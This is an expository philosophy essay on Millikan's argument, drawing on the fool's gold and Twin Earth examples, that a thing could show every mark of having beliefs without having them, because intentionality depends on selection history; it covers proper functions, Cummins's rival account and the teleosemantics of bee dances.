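# Whether showing the marks of intentionality is enough to have it: Millikan's fool's gold and XYZ examples

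## How can something have the marks of gold or water and not be it?

Fool's gold is a mineral that looks like gold but is not gold. XYZ is an imaginary liquid that the American philosopher Hilary Putnam invented in the 1970s. It looks, tastes and pours like water but has a different chemical make-up, so Putnam held that it is not water. Ruth Garrett Millikan, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, uses both examples in an argument about minds. She argues that something could talk and act in every way as if it had beliefs and still have none, because a history of selection is what makes a state a belief, and present behaviour cannot supply that history. Whether she is right matters when people have to judge from the outside whether something understands, as they now do with computer programs that hold conversations.

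The argument is an analogy from minerals and liquids to minds, so it depends on what the fool's gold and XYZ examples establish about gold and water. The two examples are quite different.

### Pyrite and gold

Prospectors mistake at least three minerals for gold. The US Geological Survey (USGS), in *Think you know which mineral Fool's Gold is?*, names pyrite, chalcopyrite and biotite, a mica whose flakes flash in stream sediment. Pyrite, an iron sulfide (FeS2), is the one most often mistaken for gold. It has two of gold's marks, a yellowish hue from its sulfur and a metallic lustre from its iron. Gold in veins typically sits in quartz together with pyrite, according to the Handbook of Mineralogy's *Gold* (2001), and some pyrite has real gold in its structure, so even people who know about fool's gold can misidentify it.

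Pyrite and gold have little in common beyond colour and lustre. The Indiana Geological Survey, in *Pyrite (Fool's Gold)*, says that colour is about all they share, and even that differs slightly, since pyrite is brassy yellow and most gold is bright orange-yellow. Anyone with a nail, a hammer and a piece of unglazed porcelain can tell them apart. In the table below, the figures for gold come from the Handbook of Mineralogy, and most of those for pyrite come from the University of Minnesota's *Pyrite group of Sulfides minerals*. The porcelain and metal-point tests are in USGS's *Mineral: Chalcopyrite*. Hardness is on the Mohs scale, which runs from 1 for talc to 10 for diamond.

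| | Gold | Pyrite |
|---|---|---|
| Density relative to water | 19.3 | about 5 |
| Hardness | 2.5–3 | 6–6.5 |
| Streak on unglazed porcelain | golden yellow | greenish or brownish black |
| Under a metal point | dents like soft lead | flakes, powders or crumbles |
| Under a hammer | flattens | breaks up |
| Composition | the element gold (Au) | iron sulfide (FeS2) |

A lump of gold weighs almost four times as much as a lump of pyrite of the same size. Pyrite also scratches glass and is too hard for most knife blades to mark. Crystal shape is a less reliable test. The University of Minnesota lists flat crystal faces as a sign of pyrite because, it says, gold has none, but the Handbook of Mineralogy describes gold cubes and octahedra, usually crude or rounded. A prospector who relied on crystal shape alone would sometimes discard gold.

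All the tests above the bottom row of the table are everyday tests, so people can tell pyrite from gold without chemistry. Pyrite has a couple of the marks of gold but lacks most of the others, and the ones it lacks are just as ordinary, such as gold's weight in the hand, its softness and the colour of the line it leaves.

### What makes gold gold

Here, a mark is a feature by which people recognise members of a kind. Colour, density and streak are all marks of gold. Density and streak are more reliable than colour because fewer lookalikes share them, but they are not what makes a thing gold. Philosophers use "nature" or "real essence" for the underlying property that makes something a member of a kind and explains why the members are alike. On the usual account, gold's nature is its atomic number, 79, which is the number of protons in the nucleus of each atom. Gold's softness, colour and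 high density follow from the structure of these atoms.

John Locke drew a version of this distinction in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Real Essence*, the real essence of a piece of gold is the internal constitution that causes its observable qualities, and Locke thought that nobody knew what this constitution was. The nominal essence is an idea that people put together from qualities they have noticed: a yellowish, heavy, malleable metal that dissolves in aqua regia (a mixture of strong acids) but not in sulfuric acid. Locke held that the nominal essence alone settles what counts as gold, a view that most later writers on the subject have wanted to reverse. He granted that nature makes things alike, but thought it does so in far too many ways, so people have to choose which likenesses go into a definition.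 He also pointed to births of "monsters" and other creatures that fit no species well, which seemed to him hard to square with the idea that nature casts things in a fixed set of moulds.

On Locke's view, being gold is just having all the marks in the definition. Pyrite is not a counterexample, because it is brittle and Locke's definition requires gold to be malleable. A counterexample would have to meet the whole definition and still not be gold.

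Saul Kripke argued that a substance could have the marks of gold without being gold, in lectures of January 1970 that became *Naming and Necessity*. He was arguing most directly against Immanuel Kant, who had written that being a yellow metal is part of the concept of gold. Kripke asks his audience to suppose that gold is really blue, and that it looks yellow only because of an optical illusion produced by some peculiarity of the air around gold mines. Newspapers would then report that gold has turned out to be blue, not that gold does not exist. A thing can therefore belong to a kind even if it lacks a mark that everyone thought the kind had.

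A substance might have all the marks by which people first picked out gold and still not be gold. Kripke's example is pyrite, which he describes inconsistently. He first says it has all the appearances that people originally used to identify gold, but a few pages later he says, correctly, that it has only "many of the initial properties". In a footnote he adds that there are better pairs of "ringers", such as elements in the same column of the periodic table that closely resemble each other. The general claim does not depend on pyrite being a good ringer, but the example supports it less than its fame suggests.

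Kripke denies that chemists changed the meaning of the word "gold" by adding new tests. In his view, speakers had always used the word for a kind of thing they knew through samples, and they later found out more about that kind. He makes the same point with animals. If explorers found creatures that looked exactly like tigers but proved to be reptiles, nobody would conclude that some tigers are reptiles. Reptiles that looked like cats would be "fool's cats". People could have said so before anyone had looked inside a tiger, as long as they supposed, correctly, that tigers form a single kind.

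Kripke also holds a stronger thesis. Given that gold has atomic number 79, nothing without that number could have been gold in any possible circumstances. If the mountains that now hold gold had held pyrite instead, that pyrite would still not have been gold. On this view, scientists discover a necessary truth by experiment. In *Names and Natural Kind Terms*, a set of teaching notes, Louis deRosset (2011) is unconvinced that Kripke ever argues for this thesis. According to deRosset, Kripke only defends it against objections, and the argument that readers tend to supply for him is faulty. That argument starts from the premise that "heat" and "the motion of molecules" each name the same thing in every possible world where they name anything, which leaves open a world with heat and no molecules. The doubt seems fair, but it does not affect the comparison with minds, which needs only the claim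 that in the actual world a thing may have the marks of gold and not be gold.

### Twin Earth

Pyrite fails everyday tests for gold, and Kripke mentions closer lookalikes only in a footnote. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Hilary Putnam (1975) described a case in which the lookalike and the real substance give the same results on all everyday tests.

1. Somewhere in the galaxy there is a planet, Twin Earth, very much like Earth. Some of its people speak English, and each person on Earth may, if the reader likes, have an identical copy there.
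2. The liquid that fills its lakes and falls as rain is not H2O. It has a long and complicated formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell it from water. It tastes the same and quenches thirst.
3. A spaceship arrives from Earth. The crew at first assume that "water" means the same on both planets. Then they find out what the liquid is, and report home that on Twin Earth the word "water" means XYZ.
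4. Now go back to 1750, before either planet had the chemistry to tell. An English speaker on Earth, Oscar1, has a counterpart on Twin Earth, Oscar2, who matches him in appearance, feelings, thoughts and inner monologue.
5. Even so, Putnam says, Oscar1's word "water" applied to H2O and Oscar2's applied to XYZ, in 1750 just as much as in 1950. The two men understood the word differently and could not have known it.

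Putnam wanted to refute a theory of language on which what goes on in a speaker's head determines what the speaker's words apply to. He summed up his conclusion as "'meanings' just ain't in the head". The comparison with minds uses only the verdict in step 3, that XYZ is not water, although it would have passed any test for water that anyone in 1750 knew how to run.

Putnam's explanation of how later chemists could correct speakers in 1750 about what is water starts from how people teach the word. Someone points at a glass and says "this is water", meaning roughly whatever is the same liquid as this, provided that the glass holds the same stuff as most of what we call water (and not, say, gin). Two samples are the same liquid if both are liquids and they agree in their important physical properties, and it may take any amount of research to find out whether they do. The everyday tests pick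 out the samples, and the make-up of the samples then sets the standard. A liquid that passes the tests but lacks that make-up is not water, whether it is found on another planet or in an odd puddle on Earth.

Putnam uses gold to answer the objection that "water" in 1750 simply meant whatever passed the tests of 1750. Suppose that Archimedes had a piece of metal that no one in his day could have told from gold, but that a modern laboratory could. Putnam thinks Archimedes would have been wrong to call it gold. He imagines modern chemists running experiments while Archimedes watches. The metal might separate into two when melted, or vaporise at a different temperature from the rest of his gold. Even without knowing the theory, Archimedes would come to suspect that the piece was not gold, rather than insist that passing his tests was enough to make it gold. This is a good reply because it explains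 why anyone tries to improve a test for gold. If gold were whatever passed the current test, a new test could only change what was being tested for, and could not be a better test for gold.

Still, the judgment that XYZ is not water is an intuition, and Putnam's whole argument depends on it, a point stressed in the University of Washington's teaching notes on the paper. John Searle, another American philosopher, found it at least as natural to keep using "water" for anything with water's basic everyday properties. Experimenters have since asked ordinary speakers what they would say.

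Putnam hedged his verdict more than people who cite it usually do. He held that which physical properties are important depends on the interests of whoever is asking. Normally they are the properties that specify what a thing consists of, but a person who uses XYZ as water may sometimes call it water without error. Some words of this sort also have no single hidden structure behind them. "Jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have the same texture but different chemistry. Had both H2O and XYZ been plentiful on Earth, Putnam says, people would rightly have said that there were two kinds of water, and visitors to Twin Earth would have reported finding the XYZ kind. Similarly, some diseases, such as tuberculosis, have a common cause behind their symptoms, while others have turned out to have only the symptoms in common. In cases like those, whether something falls under the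 word depends on its surface features, because there is no shared hidden structure.

XYZ is not water because the samples people call water share a hidden structure that XYZ lacks, and because people care about that structure when they use the word. The example doesn't show that marks never suffice. Anyone who applies it to beliefs has to assume that beliefs also share a hidden structure, and that people care about that structure when they use the word "belief". Belief might be like water in these respects, but it might instead be like jade, or like a disease that consists only of its symptoms.

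### How the two examples differ

Writers often mention fool's gold and XYZ together, and both illustrate the general point that something can have some of the marks of a kind without belonging to it. But they differ greatly in how closely they resemble the real thing, which affects what each example can prove.

Putnam describes a case that falls between pyrite and XYZ in how hard the substitute is to detect. In his example, the pots and pans on Twin Earth are molybdenum, only an expert can tell molybdenum pans from aluminium ones, and Twin Earth's speakers have swapped the two metals' names. Ordinary visitors from Earth would suspect nothing, but a metallurgist among them would easily find out. Pyrite is easier to detect, since a piece of porcelain is enough to tell it from gold and the test hardly needs an expert. XYZ is harder, since no expert on either planet could have told it from water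 in 1750, when the necessary science did not yet exist.

Someone who suspects that a stone is fool's gold can check by testing it further. If it is pyrite, some ordinary test will show it, and if it keeps passing tests, the suspicion should fade. A critic who says that something "only looks yellow" implies that it will fail some other test, so the critic should name that test or at least give reason to expect one.

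Calling something XYZ is a different charge from calling it fool's gold. More everyday tests can't settle it, because the person making the charge has already conceded that the thing will pass them. That person has to say what the nature of the real thing is, give some reason to believe this, and give grounds for saying that the suspect lacks that nature. Chemists could do this for water. They could say what water consists of, and their answer explained why water boils, freezes and dissolves things as it does. Without that background, the charge that a liquid had every mark of water but was not water would have been empty. An XYZ charge is the more powerful of the two because passing everyday tests can't answer it, but for the same reason it is much harder to support.

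XYZ also doesn't match water perfectly. Putnam says only that it matches water at normal temperatures and pressures, and a chemist with a sample can tell them apart. XYZ differs from water in its present composition, as pyrite does from gold, so neither example involves two things that differ only in their past.

### Beliefs and their marks

A prospector pans a stream, finds pyrite, and believes there is gold in the pan. The belief is about what is in the pan, and it is false. That evening, the prospector thinks about the rich vein they expect to find upstream. The thought is about something even though there is no vein.

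Philosophers call this aboutness "intentionality", a term that does not refer specifically to intending to do something. Beliefs, desires, perceptions and sentences all have intentionality, and any state that has it is an intentional state. Nobody can kick a ball that does not exist, but people often think about things that do not exist. They also misrepresent things that do exist, as when the prospector takes pyrite for gold. A theory of intentionality has to explain how a physical state, in a brain or anywhere else, could be about something nonexistent or misrepresent something real.

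The modern use of "intentionality" comes from Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century German philosopher who thought that intentionality separates the mental from everything else. Millikan, in *Naturalizing Intentionality*, reads Brentano as equating it with a capacity to stand in a real relation to something nonexistent. A false belief, for example, seems to correspond to a nonexistent fact in the same way that a true belief corresponds to a real one. Millikan thinks Brentano was wrong to find this only in minds, because any purpose can go unfulfilled. A stomach may fail to digest food, which is its purpose, and the reflex that shuts the eye to keep out sand may act too late. Yet a stomach is not about anything. If that is right, things without intentionality can also fail at their purposes, and an account of intentionality will need more than the possibility of failure.

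One might object that stomachs have purposes only by analogy with tools, which people design with a purpose in mind. Millikan answers that this begs the question by assuming that a real purpose needs a mind behind it. She is right as a point of logic, but her answer does not yet show that a stomach's purpose is a purpose in the full sense. That requires her account of how such purposes arise from selection.

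People can't see another person's beliefs directly, so they go by marks, usually apt speech, sensible inference and action that suits the circumstances. The prospector shouts "gold!", works out that the find will cover a debt, hides the pan from the neighbours and comes back with a shovel. From this an observer can tell that the prospector has a belief and roughly what it is. The observer can even tell that the belief is false, because the prospector's actions would suit gold but not pyrite.

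Two questions about these marks are easy to confuse: whether talking and acting in this way is evidence that something has beliefs, and whether it is what having beliefs consists in. The answers differ for gold, since a golden streak is excellent evidence of gold but being gold does not consist in leaving one. For a disease that is only a cluster of symptoms, the answer to both questions is yes, because whoever has the symptoms has the disease.

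The marks of gold or water can be good evidence that it is present without being what makes it gold or water. Some people argue that because the marks are not the thing itself, they are no evidence of it, but assayers rely on such marks to identify gold. Others argue that because the marks are all anyone has to go on, the thing is nothing more than its marks, but a metal could have passed every test Archimedes had for gold without being gold. How good a mark is as evidence also depends on which lookalikes are around. On Earth, a clear, drinkable liquid in a lake is almost certainly H2O, while on Twin Earth a liquid with exactly the same marks never is. Judging how far to trust the marks therefore requires knowing something about the surroundings.

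The word "functional" causes a similar confusion, because writers on the mind use it in two senses. A state's function can be its causal role, meaning what brings the state about now and what it brings about in turn. It can also be what the state is for. Millikan calls this the state's proper function, and it is determined by the past selection of the state's ancestors. A stomach paralysed by disease no longer plays the causal role of a stomach, but it is still for digesting food.

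Behaviourism and functionalism both explain what it is to have a belief without appealing to history. Behaviourism is the view that to have a belief is to be disposed to speak and act in certain ways. Functionalism, which uses "function" to mean causal role, is the view that to have a belief is to be in an inner state with the right causes and effects, including effects on other inner states. A behaviourist must accept that anything with all the right dispositions has the belief. A functionalist can deny this, because a device might produce the right words and movements by the wrong inner workings, and a functionalist could treat such a device much as a chemist treats XYZ. To oppose functionalism, Millikan therefore needs a case in which something's inner states also have the right causes and effects, but it still believes nothing.

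## What is Millikan's argument that the marks of intentionality are not enough?

Millikan (1989) asks readers of *In Defense of Proper Functions* to imagine that randomly moving molecules come together by cosmic accident and suddenly form an exact double of the reader. The double's inner states have the same tendencies to cause one another, and to cause speech and movement, as the reader's own. Yet Millikan holds that the double's heart does not have the purpose of circulating blood, its eyes do not have the purpose of helping it find its way, and its scratching when it itches has no purpose either.

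Millikan had already described this double in her first book, *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). She wrote there that it would have "no ideas, no beliefs, no intentions" because its evolutionary history would be wrong, a passage she quotes in *On Swampkinds* (1996).

### The fool's gold and XYZ passage

Millikan argues that the heart of a person's perfect double would have no purpose, but would "merely display enough marks of purposiveness to fool even very sophisticated people". She acknowledges that many people find it obvious that the copy has whatever purpose the original has, and calls her own reply brazen. She compares such cases to fool's gold or, better, since the double is fictional, to XYZ, the stuff that looks like water on Twin Earth. Plenty of people who know their language perfectly well have mistaken fool's gold for gold, and anyone who suddenly arrived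 on Twin Earth would mistake XYZ for water. In the same way, many people would mistakenly say that the double's heart had a purpose.

The comparison in this passage is about the purposes of hearts, eyes and scratching, not about beliefs. To get an argument about beliefs, a reader has to combine the passage with Millikan's verdict on the double's mind and her account of how beliefs depend on purposes.

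Millikan says she prefers XYZ to fool's gold because the double is imaginary, but a better reason is that the double, like XYZ, passes every everyday test. Unlike XYZ, the double differs from the original only in its past, so no examination could tell the two apart. Neither gold nor water is therefore a precedent for what Millikan says about the double, and she needs a further argument that a thing's nature can lie in its history.

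Millikan does not expect anyone to meet such a double because, she says, nothing nearly as complex and well fitted for survival has ever existed without the right sort of history. In the actual world, having the right present properties is "an infallible index" of having purposes. She compares this to litmus paper, which turns red in acid. Turning litmus red is an excellent sign of acidity, but it is not what acidity is. In a footnote she adds that her argument does not depend on how unlikely the double is. Litmus might turn red in some odd neutral solution, which would make it a fallible test without changing what acidity is.

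This makes her position less sceptical than the fool's gold comparison suggests. On Millikan's view, someone who watches an unfamiliar animal stalk its prey has about as good evidence of purpose as there could be. She denies only that having a purpose consists in the stalking or the machinery behind it. Her claim that the index is infallible also depends on which lookalikes exist, and it would become false if a new sort turned up.

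### An argument about beliefs

The argument about beliefs has three premises. The wording here is a reconstruction from several of Millikan's works.

1. The features by which people recognise believers, such as apt speech and fitting action, are marks of having beliefs. They do not define belief.
2. Where a kind has an underlying nature, that nature decides what belongs to it.
3. Intentional states are a kind of this sort, and their nature is a matter of proper function, which depends on history.

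So a thing could show all the marks of having intentional states and have none.

An opponent can accept the first two premises and still reject the conclusion. A functionalist, for example, can say that the underlying nature of belief is a pattern of inner causes and effects that the double also has. The argument therefore depends mainly on the premise about proper function, which combines the claims that purposes depend on history and that intentional states depend on purposes.

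### Definitions that describe and definitions that discover

Philosophers have often tried to say what a thing is by analysing the concept of it. They look for necessary and sufficient conditions for applying a word, and they test a proposal by inventing cases and asking whether the word would apply. Several, including Ernest Nagel and Larry Wright, used this method against accounts of biological function that rely on natural selection. They argued that William Harvey announced the function of the heart without knowing about natural selection, so natural selection cannot be part of what "function" means.

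Millikan replies that this objection works only against someone who is analysing the concept of function, which she is not. She distinguishes three sorts of definition. A stipulative definition says how a writer will use a word. A descriptive definition lists the marks people attend to when they apply the word. A theoretical definition states what the thing turned out to be, as when a scientist says that water is H2O or that gold is the element with atomic number 79. Her definition of function is, roughly, theoretical. Harvey's ignorance of natural selection therefore doesn't count against it, just as "water is H2O" isn't refuted by the fact that people talked about water long before anyone had heard of hydrogen.

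A theoretical definition can also reveal that a word covers several things. Consumption, one of Millikan's examples, turned out to be several respiratory diseases, chiefly tuberculosis. She grants that "function" might have turned out like this, or like "jade". She claims that one phenomenon lies behind the functions of kidneys, screwdrivers, greeting rituals and adverbs, and this is a factual claim that could have been false.

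If the definition is theoretical, an imaginary counterexample cannot refute it. Chemists do not worry that people can conceive of a world in which water turns out not to be H2O. Millikan (2010) gives a more general reason in *On Knowing the Meaning; With a Coda on Swampman*. The methods speakers use to decide whether a basic empirical word applies do not fix its meaning, so armchair reflection on those methods cannot reveal that meaning. She thinks philosophers who use accidental doubles against theories like hers mistakenly rely on such reflection.

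This defence is fair, but it rules out intuitions about the double as evidence for Millikan's definition as well as against it. A reader's feeling that the double has no purposes therefore doesn't support her. The support has to come from how much the definition explains. Millikan accepts this, saying that such a definition can ultimately be defended only by a series of illustrations of its usefulness.

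Millikan also remarks that her theories don't depend on whether "proper function" is merely a term she has stipulated. Her argument about the double does depend on this, because if the term is a stipulation, the double lacks proper functions in her sense but may still have purposes in the ordinary sense. The comparison with fool's gold needs her stronger claim that purposes have turned out to be proper functions.

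Most theories of belief in this tradition have the same aim, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls them "real nature" theories. Their defenders hold that people can be good at recognising beliefs without being experts on what beliefs fundamentally are, just as they can recognise water without knowing its chemistry. Critics dispute whether belief has a hidden nature at all, but a defender of the first premise needs to show only that someone can recognise a thing without knowing what it is.

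### Kinds whose nature lies in the past

All samples of gold share an inner structure that makes them gold, and the same is true of water. If every natural kind worked this way, biological species would not be natural kinds. Millikan points out that any two people have different genes from the same pool, and that nearly every gene in the human pool comes in more than one version. Biologists classify organisms into species by descent, so an animal without dogs for parents is not a dog, however much it resembles one. Yet a student who dissects one frog learns about frogs in general, much as a student who experiments on one sample of sulphur learns about sulphur.

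Millikan therefore works with a wider category, the real kind. A real kind is a group whose members are alike for a reason, so that what people learn from some of them holds fairly reliably of the others. The nature of the kind is whatever explains the likeness. For gold and water, that is inner constitution. Frogs are alike because their genes are copies of earlier frogs' genes, because selection in the same niche keeps removing harmful mutations, and because the genes in a shared pool have to work together. Millikan even counts 1969 Plymouth Valiants as a rough real kind.

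Unlike gold and water, species give Millikan an example of a kind whose nature is historical. An animal that matched a dog molecule for molecule would still not be a dog, as biologists use the word, if it had no dogs among its ancestors. This does not show that belief also has a historical nature, because the reasons for grouping animals by descent may not apply to states of mind. The case for a historical view of belief depends on what functions are.

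### Proper function

A thing's proper function is, very roughly, what its ancestors did that explains why it is there. Millikan gives two conditions and says that meeting one of them is necessary, and close to sufficient, for an item to have an effect F as a proper function:

1. The item is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that did F, partly because of properties that the copying passed on. It exists because those earlier items did F. The item then has F as a direct proper function.
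2. The item is the product of a device that, in its circumstances, has F as a proper function and normally brings F about by producing an item like this one. The item then has F as a derived proper function.

A heart's direct proper function is to pump blood. The hearts of a person's ancestors pumped blood, which helped the ancestors survive and reproduce, and so the genes for building such hearts spread. Pumping is the heart's function because this history explains why the person has a heart. Ancestral hearts also made a thumping sound, but the sound didn't help spread the genes, so it is a side effect. A heart that can't pump because of disease still has this function, because the function is defined by what earlier hearts did.

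The standard example of a derived function is the chameleon's skin, which Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013) work through in *Millikan and Her Critics*. In the simplified version used in these discussions, a mechanism in the skin rearranges pigment until the animal matches whatever it is sitting on, which hides it from predators. The mechanism has the direct function of producing that match. Suppose a chameleon sits on a surface unlike any a chameleon has sat on before, and its skin takes on a new pattern. The pattern has no ancestors, but it still has the function of hiding this chameleon on this surface, because it derives that function from the mechanism that made it. If the mechanism misfires and turns the animal green on brown bark, the green color still has the function of concealing the animal, even though it fails to do so.

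Derived functions matter because most beliefs and desires are new. Natural selection has had no chance to favour the desire to climb Mount Everest backward or the belief that persimmons cure mumps, two examples from Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995). It has favoured the mechanisms by which people form beliefs and desires. Individual beliefs and desires get their functions from these mechanisms, just as the new pattern gets its function from the chameleon's skin.

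Selection need not work through genes. Millikan also allows proper functions to behaviour that an animal has learned by trial and error, to customs and words that people pick up from one another, and to tools that people copy because earlier ones worked. People can copy these things without knowing their function. Makers' and users' intentions can confer functions too. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* gives the example of a screwdriver, whose direct function is to turn screws. When somebody picks it up to drive a particular screw into a particular piece of wood, it derives the further function of driving that screw.

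A thing may perform its proper function only rarely. The blink reflex shuts the eye whenever something comes close, though most of the time nothing would have hit the eye anyway. A few useful blinks were enough to preserve the reflex. Similarly, most small animals with protective colouring are eventually eaten by predators, even though the colouring's function is to prevent that.

The definition needs some tightening. The forelimbs of a penguin's ancestors were selected for flight, but nobody thinks a penguin's flippers are for flying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders of historical accounts therefore count only recent selection, including selection that maintains a trait by removing harmful mutations. This is a reasonable repair, and it still makes function depend on the past.

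### Function without history

The American philosopher Robert Cummins published the main rival account in 1975. He was interested in how scientists explain a complex capacity of a system. They break it into simpler capacities of the system's parts, as in a flow chart, and show how these combine to produce it. For Cummins, a part's function is what it contributes to the capacity the scientist wants to explain, regardless of purposes, designers or history. A heart has the function of pumping because pumping is what it contributes to circulation, and the double's heart contributes the same thing.

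Millikan thinks highly of this account as an explanation of what it is for a thing to function *as* a pump, but she wants to know what it is for a thing to be *for* pumping. A scientist explaining how soil stays moist can properly say that clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle, but clouds are not for anything. According to Ryder and colleagues, Cummins holds that only the investigator's interests single out one capacity of a system over another.

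The more serious difficulty is that, on Cummins's account, a thing that cannot perform a function does not have that function. Cummins writes that if something functions as a pump, it must be capable of pumping. But a diseased heart may be incapable of pumping even though pumping is still what it is for, and a can opener may be too badly made to open any can and still be a can opener.

Someone who wants to explain defects without appealing to history could say that a diseased heart counts as defective because most hearts pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes versions of this statistical answer to Christopher Boorse, Carl Craver and Tim Lewens. Cases like the blink reflex are a problem for it, because they usually do nothing useful. Millikan also argues that before anyone can count how many can openers work, something has to make the broken ones can openers.

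Resembling working examples of a kind is neither enough nor required for a thing to belong to that kind. A piece of driftwood may be shaped exactly like an oar without being one, and scratches left by a glacier may look exactly like the word "green" without being a word. A can opener built on an entirely new principle might resemble no earlier can opener and fail to work, but it would still be a can opener. In each of these cases, classifying the thing by its origin gives the right answer.

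Another option is to define purpose by what a thing is disposed to do. A mouse is disposed to get away from cats, but not if it is under water, or at a temperature of a thousand degrees Fahrenheit, or has just eaten cyanide. People who define purpose this way usually specify that they mean dispositions under normal conditions. Millikan argues that normal conditions cannot be average conditions in the universe, which are close to those of empty space. They cannot be the average conditions of mice either, because if somebody threw every mouse except Amos into outer space, Amos's main disposition under normal conditions would then be to explode. They also cannot be the conditions in which a mouse would do best, since those include a world without cats. She concludes that normal conditions for a mouse are those in which the dispositions of earlier mice actually helped them to survive, so anyone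 who defines purpose by normal conditions is already relying on history.

In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan (2000) finds a similar slip in how people explain Cummins's account. They often give circuit diagrams and computer programs as examples of functional analysis. But the circuit diagram that comes with a clothes dryer shows how its makers meant it to work. The diagram is useful mainly when the dryer breaks, and a broken dryer is not disposed to work as the diagram shows.

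These arguments are strong against anyone who thinks that malfunction is a real feature of hearts and wants to explain it by statistics or present dispositions, but weaker against someone who denies that it is a real feature. Some of Cummins's defenders say that biology does not need malfunction. They could add that a diseased heart "fails" only in the sense that it does not do what patients and doctors want. That view is tenable for hearts but much harder to extend to beliefs. Wanting is itself an intentional state, so appealing to what observers want cannot explain in general how states come to be about things.

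Millikan says she explains natural purposes by their history because this covers the actual cases in which people ascribe functions. She allows that another account might do the same, though she knows of none that has succeeded. Her claim that purposes depend on history is thus an inference to the best available explanation, and a good non-historical account of normal conditions would weaken it.

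### How a honeybee's dance can be false

Even if purposes depend on history, beliefs might not, because something can have a purpose without being about anything, as a stomach does. Millikan therefore has to explain what makes some things with purposes also be about the world. Her favourite example is the dance by which a honeybee directs other bees to nectar.

1. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances. This bee, or the mechanism in it that generates the dance, is the producer.
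2. Other bees watch. Mechanisms in them turn the pattern of the dance into a direction of flight. These mechanisms are the consumers, and their function is to get the watching bees to nectar.
3. Dances differ from one another in a systematic way. Each change in the pattern corresponds to a change in the position of the nectar relative to the hive and the sun. Millikan calls this correspondence a mapping rule.
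4. When earlier bees followed dances and reached nectar, they succeeded because there was nectar at the place that the rule paired with the dance. A general explanation of their success has to mention this condition, so Millikan calls it a Normal condition. She writes the word with a capital because it has nothing to do with what usually happens.
5. This condition is what the dance represents, namely that there is nectar at such a place.

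Now suppose a bee performs a dance that the rule pairs with a bare patch of ground. The dance is false, and the bees that watch it fly there and find nothing. It is about nectar that does not exist, but this involves no mysterious relation to a nonexistent thing, because the successes of earlier bees settled which place each dance corresponds to.

On this account, a dance's function is to get bees to nectar, and its descriptive content is a condition that must hold for it to perform this function in the way that earlier dances did. In *Troubles with Wagner's Reading of Millikan*, Millikan complains of critics who read her as saying that the dance's meaning is simply its function.

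Many other conditions must also hold. Bees need oxygen to fly, for instance, so a critic may ask why the dance does not mean that oxygen is present. Ryder and colleagues answer with the example of the beaver, which slaps its tail on the water to send other beavers to safety. The fleeing beavers need oxygen as much as they need the slap to coincide with danger. But the time and place of the slap vary with the time and place of danger, not with anything about oxygen, so only danger figures in the mapping rule.

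That reply works for conditions that stay the same from one occasion to the next, but less well for conditions on the thing represented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection about frogs, which snap at small dark moving things. An infected fly does the frog no good, so perhaps the frog's perception means "food that is not infected". The location of healthy food varies with the frog's perception just as the location of food does, so the mapping rule alone does not determine which of the two the perception represents.

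Paul Pietroski invented a harder case, which the same article describes. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the sensation, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's account, the brain state means that there are fewer snorf this way. Yet a kimu with the mutation may never have seen a snorf, and would eagerly join a crowd of them if somebody planted a red flag in their midst. Most people would say that the kimu sees red and likes it.

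Millikan accepts the result. She says that what causes a representation need not be what it represents, since a tortoise can represent something as nutritious although nothing can look nutritious in itself. The result is still a problem for her, because it is far from the content that anyone would assign by watching the animal. But it counts against only one part of her theory, the idea that content depends on what benefited the consumer. Karen Neander, who also defends a historical account, holds that sensory systems have the function of responding to certain things and carrying information about them, which allows one to say that the kimu represent red. Someone can therefore reject Millikan's verdict on the kimu and still hold that content depends on history.

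### From dances to beliefs

A bee's dance is simpler than a belief. Millikan says that it both indicates where the nectar is and directs the bees to go there. People mostly have separate states for these two jobs. A desire has the function of guiding a person to bring about what would satisfy it, even when nothing could satisfy it, as with the desire to square the circle. A belief works more like the descriptive side of the dance. In Millikan's example, a person believes that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. The belief's consumer is the person's decision-making apparatus. For the belief to help this apparatus satisfy a desire to stay dry, in the way that such apparatus has succeeded in the past, there has to be an umbrella in the closet, and the belief is false if there isn't one.

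Whether a belief is true does not depend on how its producer formed it. In an example that Ryder and colleagues discuss, someone concludes from mistaken evidence that a certain philosopher is in the next room, and the philosopher happens to be there. The belief serves its consumer as well as it would have if the evidence had been good. This is one reason Millikan bases content on the success of consumers and rejects the view that representations have the function of carrying information.

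On Millikan's account, an animal's state can be about something even if the animal doesn't understand what it is about, provided that the state belongs to a system with the right history. She notes that dancing bees apparently do not understand their own dances, since they return to the nectar by the same roundabout route on which they first found it, while the bees that watched them fly straight there.

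The accidental double does not meet even this condition. No earlier consumers ever succeeded by using states like its own, so nothing has settled what those states are supposed to correspond to, even if the double walks to the closet, finds no umbrella and looks annoyed. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, divides the reasoning into two claims, that there is no content without norms and that a thing with no relevant past falls under no norms. Lalor accepts the first claim but argues that the double could come under norms very quickly. Millikan also argues that an activity with no purpose is not thinking, just as an organ that focuses light for no purpose is not an eye. She applies this to whole believers as well. Daniel Dennett holds that present patterns of rational behaviour are enough to make something a believer, but Millikan claims that intentional systems are "as essentially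 designed as magnets are aligned", and that natural selection designs them.

Millikan thinks that people resist this conclusion mainly because of a belief about their own minds. Someone who intends to open a window seems to know the intention simply by having it. Nobody knows their evolutionary history that way, so it can seem that their intentions could not depend on it. Millikan calls the assumption behind this argument, that a person's meanings must be open to that person's own inspection, "meaning rationalism", and says that she knows of no one who has argued for it. Putnam's Twin Earth story had already undermined it, since what Oscar1 meant by "water" depended on something outside his head that he could not have discovered by reflection. Millikan asks why, if a person's relation to the liquid in the local lakes can help to fix what the person means, a relation to the past could not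 do so too. Putnam's example does not show that the past fixes meaning, since Oscar1 is surrounded by H2O when he speaks.

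## Is behaving rationally enough for having beliefs?

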